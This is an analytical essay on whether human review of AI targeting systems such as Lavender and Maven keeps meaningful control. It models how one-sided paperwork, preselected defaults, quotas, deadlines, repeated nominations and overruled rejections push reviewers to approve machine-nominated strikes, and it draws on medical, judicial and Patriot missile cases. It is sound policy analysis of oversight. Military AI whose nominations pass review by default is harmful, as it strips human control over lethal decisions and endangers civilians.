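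CSIS thinks that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The best support for this comes from Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven from its start. He said that before such software, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If a target took 100 minutes of work and software cut the gathering from 97 minutes to seven, an analyst could handle ten targets in the same time and still spend three minutes analysing each one, so the rigour per target would not fall.

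When software gathers the files, an analyst can use the time saved to review more targets or give a single target 93 minutes of thought. A commander who wants 1,000 targets by tomorrow will choose more targets. If the error rate stays the same, ten times as many targets means ten times as many wrongful strikes. Some of the manual gathering was probably useful too, since an analyst who has to fetch a file herself may notice that it is eight years old.

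CSIS offers no error rates to support its view. Its strongest evidence is an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. That shows the work needed far fewer staff, but not whether the 20 caught as many bad targets. Manson takes the opposite view, that the ability to verify targets is quietly eroding, but she has no error rates either. The military could probably settle much of this disagreement from its own records, because Maven tags its data and lets people trace what happened afterwards.

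### Whether rejecting takes more work than approving

The idea that Lavender and Maven make a target harder to reject than to approve is an inference. Nothing in the IDF's statements, or in the accounts of the two systems by Abraham, the Post, CSIS and Manson, shows that a reviewer must write a reason to reject a target but can approve one with a single action. An internal manual may contain such a rule, or the opposite one.

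A 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff rule requires agencies to explain a vote against a target folder but not a vote for it. This is the closest thing in writing to a requirement that rejecting a target take more work than approving one. The rule does not cover a targeter clicking on a yellow box or a commander deciding whether to fire.

The rest of the inference comes from how little work approval reportedly took. If officers could adopt Lavender's list without looking at the evidence, anyone who wanted to reject a man for lack of evidence had to do work that the procedure didn't require. Anyone who holds up a strike should also expect a commander to ask why. Both points seem sound for Lavender if Abraham's sources are right. They are weaker for Maven detections, where rejecting a wrong label may well take one click, the same as accepting it.

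Cox's experience also suggests that some reviewers can say no. He reviewed thousands of target files as an American military lawyer, very often found problems that less specialised staff would have missed, and on several occasions averted a strike that would have killed civilians. But he was describing a slower war in Afghanistan, and did not say how much work an objection took. A picture of the screen where Maven users reject targets would be more informative than most of the testimony.

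In the table below, "documented" means that a military has published the step as a rule or shown it in public, though this does not prove that people follow it. "Alleged" means that individuals have described the step.

| Step | Documented | Alleged | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a Lavender nomination | An analyst examines it, an intelligence officer approves the target and a commander decides on the strike | At times, a check of about 20 seconds that the target was male | How often reviewers did no more than that |
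| Corroborating a Lavender nomination | Presence in Lavender is never enough alone | Two pieces of human-derived intelligence, then one, sometimes none | How many the rules require now |
| Rejecting a Lavender nomination | Nothing | Lawyers and commanders sometimes send targets back | What they must write, and the rejection rate |
| Accepting a Maven detection | Users confirm the software's labels on screen | A targeter clicked "accept" in quick succession, with little view of the reasons | How long users take and how often they are wrong |
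| Rejecting a Maven detection | Nothing | Nothing | Whether it takes one click or a written reason |
| Ordering a strike through Maven | A user can choose a weapon and order the strike in the same program, and a commander makes the final decision | The US can hit 5,000 targets a day | Which checks must come first, and whether one person may do every step |
| Stopping an American strike | Under the 2016 rules, an agency that disputes a target's description must give reasons, but the commander may overrule it | Military lawyers have averted strikes by raising concerns | What a refusal requires inside Maven |

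## What happens when only one answer needs written reasons

Under the American vetting rules of 2016, an agency has to explain its vote only if it disputes a target's description. A small model gives some idea of how much such a rule could influence a reviewer. Studies of doctors, judges and students help show whether people behave as the model predicts.

### The reviewer's threshold

Suppose a reviewer thinks that a target is valid with probability *p*. She puts the cost of a wrongful strike at *W* and the cost of a missed target at *M*. As in the Schmitt and Schauss inequality, she weighs each error by its probability, and she rejects when approving has the higher expected cost:

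(1 − *p*) × *W* > *p* × *M*, or *p* < *W* / (*W* + *M*).

The right-hand side is her decision threshold, the lowest probability of validity at which she approves a target. If she thinks a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, then *W* = 9, *M* = 1 and the threshold is 90%.

Now suppose that rejecting also takes effort, such as a form and some phone calls, and call the cost of that effort *c*. Rejecting costs her *p* × *M* + *c*, so she rejects only when

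*p* < (*W* − *c*) / (*W* + *M*).

With *c* = 3, the threshold drops from 90% to 60%. She thought the brick workshop was 75% likely to be assembling rockets, so she would reject it if there is no form and approve it if there is one, even though her evidence and her view of the two errors are the same in both cases.

If approving takes the same effort as rejecting, *c* appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, which puts the threshold back at 90%. If only approving takes effort, the threshold rises.

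| Who has to write reasons | She rejects when *p* is below | With *W* = 9 and *M* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | *W* / (*W* + *M*) | 90% |
| Only a reviewer who rejects, at a cost of 3 | (*W* − *c*) / (*W* + *M*) | 60% |
| Every reviewer, at a cost of 3 for either answer | *W* / (*W* + *M*) | 90% |
| Only a reviewer who approves, at a cost of 0.5 | (*W* + *c*) / (*W* + *M*) | 95% |

The last row uses a smaller penalty because there is little room above 90%. If approving carried a penalty of more than 1, she would reject even targets she was certain were valid, since the penalty for missing a target is only 1. Rejecting would have to carry a penalty of more than 9 before she approved targets she knew were invalid.

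### How much the effort weighs

Giving the form a weight of 3 means that the reviewer minds the paperwork a third as much as a wrongful strike. This is possible because the paperwork is certain and immediate, while she may never find out that a strike was wrongful. It sounds absurd, and hardly anyone would admit to it, but the weights describe how much each outcome affects her as she decides. Suppose the form would have a weight of only 0.03 if she saw the consequences of every decision. With the two errors at their full weights of 9 and 1, it would lower her threshold only to 89.7%. If she feels both errors at a hundredth of their full weight, the same form lowers it to 60%.

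A reviewer with 60 folders and a ten-hour shift has ten minutes for each. If a rejection takes 40 minutes because it needs written reasons, it uses up the time for three other folders, and more than three on a busier day. She could reasonably worry about what happens to those folders, so avoiding the extra work need not be laziness.

The threshold falls by *c* / (*W* + *M*), so the same amount of paperwork lowers it most when the stakes are lowest. For the minor fighter in the example, the threshold falls from 90% to 60%. For a target worth as much as the harm of a wrongful strike (*W* = 9, *M* = 9), it falls from 50% to 33%, and for a commander worth nine times the harm, from 10% to about 7%. The paperwork therefore lowers the threshold most for minor targets, for which scholars who favour a sliding scale want the most certainty before a strike.

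*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) contains a similar model of people who receive advice from AI. A person can accept the advice or solve the problem herself, which takes effort λ. She gains γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong. She does better to accept the advice unless her own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than λ / (γ + β). If γ + β is 10 and the effort is 1, she follows the AI even when she is up to ten percentage points more likely to be right. The gap narrows as the stakes rise, but it closes only if the effort is zero. She may know that the AI is less accurate than she is and still defer, because the "effort to override is not worth the marginal gain".

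The number of decisions a lower threshold changes depends on how the nominees' probabilities of being fighters are spread. In the earlier example, a further check sorted 100 flagged men into three groups, of whom 93%, 38% and 5% were fighters. No group fell between 60% and 90%, so a paperwork burden of 3 would change no decisions. Once the burden passes 5.2, the threshold drops below 38% and the reviewer approves all 50 men on whom the check found nothing, 31 of whom are not fighters. A force could add paperwork for years with no visible effect, until a small addition changes many decisions.

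The model assumes that the reviewer must choose one of two answers. If she can leave a folder undecided, equal effort for the two answers no longer cancels out, because she can avoid it by doing nothing, and the outcome then depends on the default. The model also assumes that she weighs errors and effort on one scale, that every written reason takes the same effort, and that nobody reads the reasons or judges her by them. Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that writing a reason doesn't change her estimate of *p*.

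### Doctors who had to justify a prescription

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for respiratory infections that antibiotics can't cure. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, reported a randomised trial of three interventions with 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. In one, called "accountable justification", the electronic record system prompted clinicians for a written reason when they went to prescribe an antibiotic for an acute respiratory infection, but not when they chose not to prescribe one. The other interventions were a list of alternative treatments and a monthly email comparing each clinician with those who prescribed least.

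By the end of the intervention, clinicians in the justification group were prescribing antibiotics inappropriately at a rate of 6.1%, compared with about 14% in the control clinics, according to USC Today. Twelve months after the prompts stopped, the justification group's rate had risen to 10.2% and the control clinics' rate had fallen to about 12%, closing most of the gap.

That is roughly what the threshold model predicts, since removing the extra effort should return the threshold to where it was. But it would also happen if the prompt had worked as a reminder and clinicians forgot once it was gone. Effort is at most part of the explanation, because the emails added no work to any single prescription and had a more lasting effect. The rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% after they stopped.

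In an earlier randomised pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the rate at which clinicians prescribed antibiotics for infections that don't call for them fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year. But the researchers found no significant link between the drop and any of the interventions, including written justification. Every clinician had taken an educational module beforehand, and that, or knowing they were in a study, may have caused most of the drop. With only about 3,000 visits a year, the pilot could also have missed a real effect. If a command introduced a rule on written reasons and its rejection rate changed, it would need a comparison group of reviewers without the rule before it could attribute the change to the rule.

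The wider evidence on prescribing is moderately encouraging. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, found that interventions that included accountability and feedback reduced prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone.

The Meeker trial supports the general idea that people do less of something when they have to justify it. The doctors had to justify acting, so the closest equivalent in targeting is a rule that reviewers must justify approving a strike. The American vetting rule instead requires reviewers to justify objecting, so by the same logic it should produce fewer objections.

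The trial's good result is much harder to carry over to target review. The researchers counted only prescriptions that medical guidelines already treated as inappropriate, so any fall was an improvement. No such guideline identifies which nominated targets are wrong. If requiring written reasons makes reviewers reject fewer targets, the lost rejections might have been careless, or they might have been the only protection for someone wrongly nominated, such as a minibus driver.

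### Judges, blame and the freedom to disagree

The doctors in the trial had no software recommending antibiotics. Judges in Kentucky do hear a recommendation based on a risk score, and they must give a reason if they depart from it.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer scores the risk that the defendant will be rearrested or fail to appear in court, then phones a judge, who sets bail within a few minutes. In the version of the score used from March 2011, the officer added up points for things such as earlier failures to appear. A total of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. From June 2011, a state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

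Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score, since the scoring stayed the same. She compared decisions before and after the law in about 131,000 cases, with high-risk defendants as a control group. Bail without money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Defendants who scored 13 and 14 posed nearly the same risk, but only those who scored 13 got the recommendation. Around that cut-off, the effect was 6.2 percentage points on a base of 16%.

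The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not done before. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

It would be wrong to credit that to the rule on giving reasons. A judge could override the recommendation by saying "flight risk" over the phone, which took almost no effort. The recommendation and the reason requirement also began at the same time, and Albright did not estimate the requirement's effect separately.

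Albright's explanation is that recommendations change how much blame judges face. A judge who releases someone on the law's recommendation can blame the legislature if the defendant commits another crime. A judge who ignored a recommendation to be harsh would be more open to blame than if there had been no recommendation. Her results fit this explanation, though they don't measure blame directly.

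In the reviewer's model, a machine's recommendation to strike might lower *W*, because some of the blame for a wrongful strike would fall on the software or whoever approved it. If *W* falls from 9 to 4, her threshold falls from 90% to 80%. The recommendation might also raise *M*, because missing a target is more embarrassing when the software had flagged it. If *M* rises to 2, the threshold falls to 67%. If she must also write up every rejection, and that adds a burden of 3, the threshold falls to 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show how paperwork that looks tolerable by itself can do a lot of damage when the reviewer already expects others to share the blame.

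Which mistakes get noticed may matter even more in targeting than in court. Albright assumes that a judge gets blamed when a released defendant offends, while nobody can tell whether a detained defendant would have behaved. This pushes judges towards detention, whereas the Kentucky recommendation pushed them towards release. A reviewer's mistake is visible when she rejects a strike on a fighter who later attacks someone, but if she approves a strike on a civilian, the records may list that civilian as an enemy. Software that recommends the strike adds to the pressure she is already under to approve it.

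But by Albright's figures, Kentucky's judges still required money or ordered detention in more than half of the cases where the law recommended leniency. The American Constitution Society (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, reported that reforms built on risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This doesn't contradict Albright, who measured the terms of bail, because a defendant may be able to pay the money and go home. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites several studies in which people frequently overrode the software, and a laboratory experiment in which algorithmic advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases.

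People don't always follow a recommendation, but frequent overriding doesn't prove that they review carefully. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Kentucky's judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. A military force that raised its rejection rate would have to check whom its reviewers were sparing as well as how many.

A judge also doesn't take orders from the person who wants the defendant locked up, whereas a targeting reviewer usually works for the commander who wants the strike. Overriding a nomination therefore probably burdens the reviewer with more than writing a few words, even if her form is just as short.

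### Job centres in Poland

In Poland, unemployed people had almost no way to object to the profile that software gave them. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, describes how job centres used a computerised tool from 2014 to 2019 to measure how employable people were and decide what help they could have. A clerk interviewed the applicant, entered the answers and got one of three profiles. Each question had a fixed set of answers, according to Niklas in *Profiling the unemployed*, with 22 for the question about the main obstacle to returning to work. Two per cent of the unemployed were placed in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

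*Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that Profile III shut people out of most employment programmes and that they could not appeal against it. In terms of the model, a rule against appeals makes objecting so hard that nobody does it, however wrong the result. The clerks were in a different position, because they met the person and had some part in what went into the computer. They are often said to have rarely changed a computed profile, but the rate alone would not show whether they agreed with it, had no time or saw no point in changing it.

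The closed list of answers is probably the most useful part of this for anyone designing a targeting review. Suppose the form for rejecting a target offers only "wrong location", "protected site" and "duplicate". A reviewer who thinks that the minibus driver's phone records would look the same if he were only a driver has no box to tick. She can tick a reason that doesn't fit, find someone with authority to add a note, or approve the target. A drop-down menu can therefore take more work than a blank field when a reviewer has an objection that nobody foresaw.

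*Profiling help for an unemployed person* describes Poland's profiling of the unemployed as having become routine. Job centre staff, the Constitutional Tribunal and the Ombudsman criticised it, and Poland abolished it in June 2019. That correction depended on people knowing their profile and being able to complain about it in public, and people on a target list can do neither.

### When the answer is already filled in

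A form that opens with "approve" selected also makes approving less work than rejecting. Psychologists and economists have studied such defaults for decades, mostly in choices about pensions, organ donation and shopping.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. In each, some people had to opt in to a choice and others had to opt out of it. The default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, this came to about 27 percentage points.

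The 58 results varied widely around the average, though. Forty-six were clearly positive, ten were indistinguishable from zero and two were clearly negative. Defaults had a stronger effect when people read them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Jachimowicz and colleagues do not list saved effort among the factors that strengthened defaults. If that holds for targeting, a preselected "approve" may influence a reviewer mainly because she thinks it is what her command wants. Making "reject" just as quick to click would not remove that influence.

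The size of the effect is also disputed, because journals tend to publish experiments that worked. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, larger effects were missing. Correcting for that would raise their estimate to 0.80, but they advised caution about the check because the studies varied so much.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from a different and larger collection of studies on "nudges", small changes to how people meet a choice. Correcting for publication bias cut the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. The paper gives no separate figure for defaults, which belong to a broader category of changes to the structure of a choice. The average effect for that category fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 using only the most precise result from each study.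 These corrected effects would shift a choice that otherwise splits evenly by roughly 6 and 11 percentage points. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the category has any average effect. Effects also varied a lot between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average one doesn't. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) drew a similar conclusion from the same collection.

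The average of these studies is therefore not a reliable guide to the effect of a preselected "approve". Knowing when defaults matter is more useful. In four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, White (2021) found that defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly. With more time the advantage was trivial or absent, and a meta-analysis that added four pilot experiments gave the same result, according to the abstract of *The Limits of Defaults*. A reviewer with 60 folders to finish is working under time pressure, the condition in which defaults had the larger effect.

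The studies closest to the paperwork in the model are those that make one option less convenient. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the average effect of added inconvenience at 0.67, about the same as the 0.58 it reports for defaults. But the estimate for inconvenience is based on five results, and the true value could plausibly be between 0.14 and 1.19.

Most people in these experiments were choosing for themselves, often about something they had no strong views on. A reviewer has training, a legal duty and someone else's life at stake, which ought to weaken a default's influence on her, but knowing that her superior may have chosen the default ought to strengthen it. The existing research doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

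### Reasons for both answers

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in which requiring equal paperwork for both answers had a considerable effect, whereas the threshold model predicts none.

Students on a data science course at an American university each wrote a short research proposal. An AI model then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it, four sound and four with a deliberate flaw, such as an invented theory with made-up references. Sixty-five students, chosen at random, only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason for each acceptance or rejection.

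| | Clicks only | Clicks and written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The small rise for sound suggestions could easily be chance, and the drop in the last row is less well supported than the drop for flawed suggestions. Still, students who wrote reasons were better at telling bad suggestions from good ones. If writing had only added effort, its effect should have cancelled out. Writing seems to have changed what they believed about each suggestion, which is the *p* that is fixed in the model.

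Tao and colleagues offer only tentative explanations for this. Writing takes time, so some of the benefit may have come from slowing down. Asking for a reason may also have hinted to students that some suggestions were bad, although students who had only become more suspicious would probably have rejected more of the sound ones too.

A third group of students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% of them did. The share was almost the same, 31%, among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately but only had to click. A targeter who clicks "accept" separately on each detection may not be thinking about each one.

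Writing reasons added a modest amount of work. Excluding students who accepted everything, the typical student took about five minutes to make eight decisions with written reasons and two minutes without, a difference of roughly 22 seconds per decision. At that rate, 60 folders would take an extra 22 minutes a day. But 22 seconds is only enough time to write a very short reason, and many of the students' reasons were nearly useless. The most common kind of reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was vague approval, such as "it's reasonable". Some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary".

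Even a correct rejection could rest on a poor reason. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be factually wrong. Another 18 rejected it solely because it didn't suit their argument, and some of them would presumably have accepted a fake theory that did. Those two kinds of rejection would look equally good in a targeting log.

Targeting reviewers would probably develop stock phrases faster than students, since they do the same task every day. "Consistent with pattern of life" would do for approving and "insufficient corroboration" for rejecting. If both answers need reasons, these phrases would remove most of the benefit. If only rejection needs one, they would help, because rejecting a target with two words takes little extra work, and the threshold stays near 90%. So the wording of a one-sided rule matters less than how supervisors respond to the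 reasons. If a supervisor accepts "insufficient corroboration", the threshold barely changes, but if the supervisor sends every such note back for more detail, it falls a great deal.

Half of the AI's suggestions were deliberately flawed, and Tao and colleagues warn against treating the acceptance rates as estimates for ordinary use. Purely as an illustration, suppose that reviewers responded the same way to 100 of the flagged men from the earlier city, 48 of them fighters. They would approve about 39 fighters and 34 non-fighters without written reasons, and about 41 fighters and 21 non-fighters with them. Written reasons would keep 13 non-fighters off the target list, but about a third of the people on it would still not be fighters.

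Requiring written reasons only for accepting a recommendation can backfire. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment that made some participants worry about how relying on an AI would look. They followed its recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often and did worse at the task. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time, but they replaced its answers with their own, which were right only about 25% of the time. Embarrassment differs from paperwork, but both discourage accepting without giving anyone better information.

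A targeting reviewer could make the same mistake if the software really were better than her. However, that experiment measured accuracy, which counts every error equally, while the reviewer in the model treats a wrongful strike as nine times as bad as a missed target. Suppose that having to justify approvals leads reviewers to reject 12 more targets, ten valid and two invalid. Their accuracy falls, because they make ten new errors and avoid only two. But if a missed target counts as one unit of harm, they avoid 18 units and cause ten, so the rule is worth having. If only one of the 12 were invalid, they would avoid nine units and cause 11, and the rule would not be worth having.

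## Silence, deadlines and overruled rejections

The threshold model does not cover the reviewer who gives no answer, perhaps because a folder is still 40 places down the queue when her shift ends. The outcome then depends on whether the system needs her consent before it acts, or acts unless she objects in time.

### Consent and objection

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out ten levels for dividing a decision between a person and a computer, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts and ignores the person. Levels 5 and 6 matter most for targeting. At level 5, which engineers call management by consent, the computer suggests an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level 6, called management by exception, the computer carries out the action unless the person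 vetoes it within a limited time.

The screen can show the same building, score and two buttons under consent and under exception. The rules differ when nobody presses either button. Suppose a reviewer leaves ten of her 60 folders unread, and 48% of those ten are valid, as in the earlier city. The force misses about five fighters under consent, whereas under exception it strikes all ten men, about five of whom are not fighters. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the unread folders do roughly ten times as much harm under exception.

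The experiments on these arrangements described here date from 2001 to 2005. They used aircraft automation and simulated drones, and did not involve reviewing intelligence files. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), each operator supervised four simulated drones attacking a list of targets under time pressure, and the experiment compared four levels of computer help. Management by exception gave the best results on several measures, but it also led to more mistaken destruction of friendly targets. A force that looked only at the other measures would have chosen it. In at least one other simulation from those years, operators performed better under management by consent, so the performance advantage of management by exception isn't settled.

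Under management by exception, an operator only has to object, but this still takes a lot of attention because the operator must follow events closely enough to notice when something is going wrong. In a simulation, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) estimated that this demand cut the number of drones one person could handle by 36%.

Requiring consent stops an action from going ahead just because nobody responded, but people can still approve a proposal they haven't understood. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents in which the aircraft's automation proposed actions that the pilots could refuse. Each descent contained a conflict, such as an air traffic control instruction that the automation was about to carry out wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict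 and let the action go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot, a US Army system of radars and missiles, is a well-documented example of a default in favour of firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

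Hawley is an Army psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s. He writes that when the Army fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched to that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to work through each step. By his account, the Army trusted automatic mode far too much after that war, and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

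During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft's identification equipment did not respond, probably because of a power failure. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. The crew launched the missile themselves, but if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces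 Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

In the Tornado case a human did consent, though training and the deadline both favoured firing. The second case comes closer to a true engagement default. Hawley writes that after the Tornado case, commanders tried to give themselves a second look before firing. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries would then fire by themselves. The first available launcher fired, and its interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot,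 Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts of that order differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing Central Command's summary, reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In the summary as quoted by NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and someone violated the procedures for doing this. The quoted wording fits Hawley's version better, but it doesn't settle what the officer meant. The summary also describes two batteries and the command centre growing more confident as they heard one another's mistaken reports. If Hawley is right, the commanders' second look failed because the officer unknowingly gave the system permission to fire.

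The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and found that its operating protocol was "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack. But the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile, false alarms would outnumber real missiles by more than four to one. The board recommended more control for operators, but it also blamed unreliable identification equipment and poor communications, so the default was one cause among several.

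The default also had benefits. The same review counted eight successes and one probable success against the nine missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation. Hawley thinks this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile can hit before the crew gets permission to fire. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the stricter rule would have done.

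TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that in December 2024, years after the Patriot cases, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that it had identified as a Houthi cruise missile. The misidentification alone doesn't show that an engagement default was involved. The argument for such a default is that defenders have only a minute or so before a missile lands. That hardly applies to a planned strike on a brick workshop, because the workshop will usually still be there the next day.

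### Batches, quotas and deadlines

A force whose rules require consent can still drift towards an objection system, for example by approving targets in batches. A commander who signs a list of 60 targets consents to the list, but each target on it goes forward unless somebody objects to it. The American process for planned strikes also ends with a signature on a list, but by then somebody has validated each target separately. The blanket permission that Israeli officers described for Lavender's lists left much less to individual review.

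A quota has a similar effect. Suppose a reviewer must approve 50 targets from her 60 nominations. If 48% of the nominations are valid, she has about 29 valid targets and can meet the quota only by approving at least 21 invalid ones. Even with a lower quota, she has to find a replacement for each target she rejects, which makes rejecting more work.

If an unanswered target folder lapses at the deadline, the system still requires consent. If the folder goes forward, the system has moved to Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, where the machine acts unless a person stops it. American vetting is somewhere in between. It is optional and doesn't bind the commander, so a missing answer apparently doesn't stop the target from going forward.

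Workload can produce the same drift without any rule about silence. Imagine ten desks, staffed around the clock with no breaks, so that each has 1,440 minutes a day. Approving a target takes 2 minutes, and rejecting one takes 30, because rejection needs written reasons. The desks must clear the queue every day. A desk that receives *n* nominations and rejects *r* of them needs

2(*n* − *r*) + 30*r* ≤ 1,440, so *r* ≤ (1,440 − 2*n*) / 28.

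| Nominations a day | Nominations per desk | Most that a desk can reject | Highest possible rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 44 | 44% |
| 2,500 | 250 | 33 | 13% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| 7,200 | 720 | 0 | 0% |

These limits hold however many nominations are invalid. At 5,000 nominations a day, the pace an unnamed official claimed for Maven, an invalid share of 10% would mean 50 bad nominations per desk. Reviewers at each desk would have to approve at least 35 of them, even if they recognised every one as invalid. If 52% were invalid, as in the earlier city, the force would need 58 desks to reject all the invalid nominations.

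The error rate of machine nominations is unknown. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that Maven, as of 2024, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in US military tests, compared with about 84% for human analysts. A correct label doesn't make an object a lawful target, and the software may have improved since. But if a similar error rate applied to nominations, a force that could reject only 3% of them would have almost no review.

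The times of 2 minutes to approve and 30 to reject are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If rejecting took 10 minutes, each desk could reject 55 of its 500 nominations, or 11%. If it took 2 minutes, the desk could reject all of them. The daily clearance rule matters even more. Without it, a desk could spend half an hour on each of 48 nominations and leave the other 452 waiting. Some targets would be missed and the commander would probably complain, but nobody would approve a strike just to empty the queue.

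Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the US Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The 5,000-a-day case gives one reason to think they are right. A human approves every target and the log contains no automatic decisions, yet at least 97% of nominations must pass.

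### Rejected targets that come back

Suppose the reviewer finds the half hour and rejects the brick workshop because nobody has shown that the farm co-operative has moved out. The software runs again that night on nearly the same data. The published American steps don't block a second nomination, and the public accounts of the Israeli systems don't describe such a block. Unless an internal rule prevents it, the workshop could be back in the queue by morning, perhaps in front of a different reviewer.

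Repeated nomination can get an invalid target through even a fairly good review, because a single approval sends it to the next step, however many times it was rejected before. Suppose an invalid target is nominated every night, and a different reviewer judges it afresh each time, with an 80% chance of rejecting it. The chance that at least one of them approves it within five nights is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If each reviewer has a 95% chance of rejecting it, the chance of at least one approval reaches 51% after 14 nights.

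This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If they all reason alike, or see that a colleague rejected the same building yesterday, the chance of an approval grows more slowly. Later steps may also catch the mistake.

Making every rejection final would be too strict, since an armed group might move into the tractor shed next month, and some rejections are wrong. A force could instead allow a new nomination only when there is new evidence that addresses the reason for the rejection, which here means evidence about the co-operative. Requiring only that the evidence be new would not be a real restriction, because software can produce new evidence of a sort every day. A seventh visit by the known member's phone raises the score from 0.87 to 0.88, but it is just as compatible with a tractor repair as the first six visits were.

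### Who may overrule a rejection

In the American process, a refusal from anyone below the commander, whether an agency or a lawyer, is mostly advice. There are good reasons for this, since the commander is responsible for the strike and may have information the reviewer lacks. The Israeli military's public statement doesn't specify whether an operational commander could go ahead if the intelligence officer refused to approve the target.

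It is also unclear whether a commander who overrules a reviewer's written objection must give written reasons. If not, the commander can undo half an hour of the reviewer's work in a moment. The public accounts of the Minab strike leave this open too.

Overruling can also change what reviewers do in the first place. Take the reviewer from the threshold model, with *W* = 9 for a wrongful strike, *M* = 1 for a missed target and *c* = 3 for the work of rejecting. Let *q* be the chance that somebody overrules her. She still does all the work of a rejection, but it prevents the strike only with probability 1 − *q*. She therefore rejects when

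(1 − *q*) × [(1 − *p*) × *W* − *p* × *M*] > *c*, or *p* < (*W* − *c* / (1 − *q*)) / (*W* + *M*).

If nobody overrules her, her threshold is 60%, as before. If commanders overrule half of all rejections, it falls to 30%. If they overrule two-thirds, it falls to zero, and she approves everything because rejecting is no longer worth the effort. Commanders would then see hardly any objections and might conclude that the software had improved.

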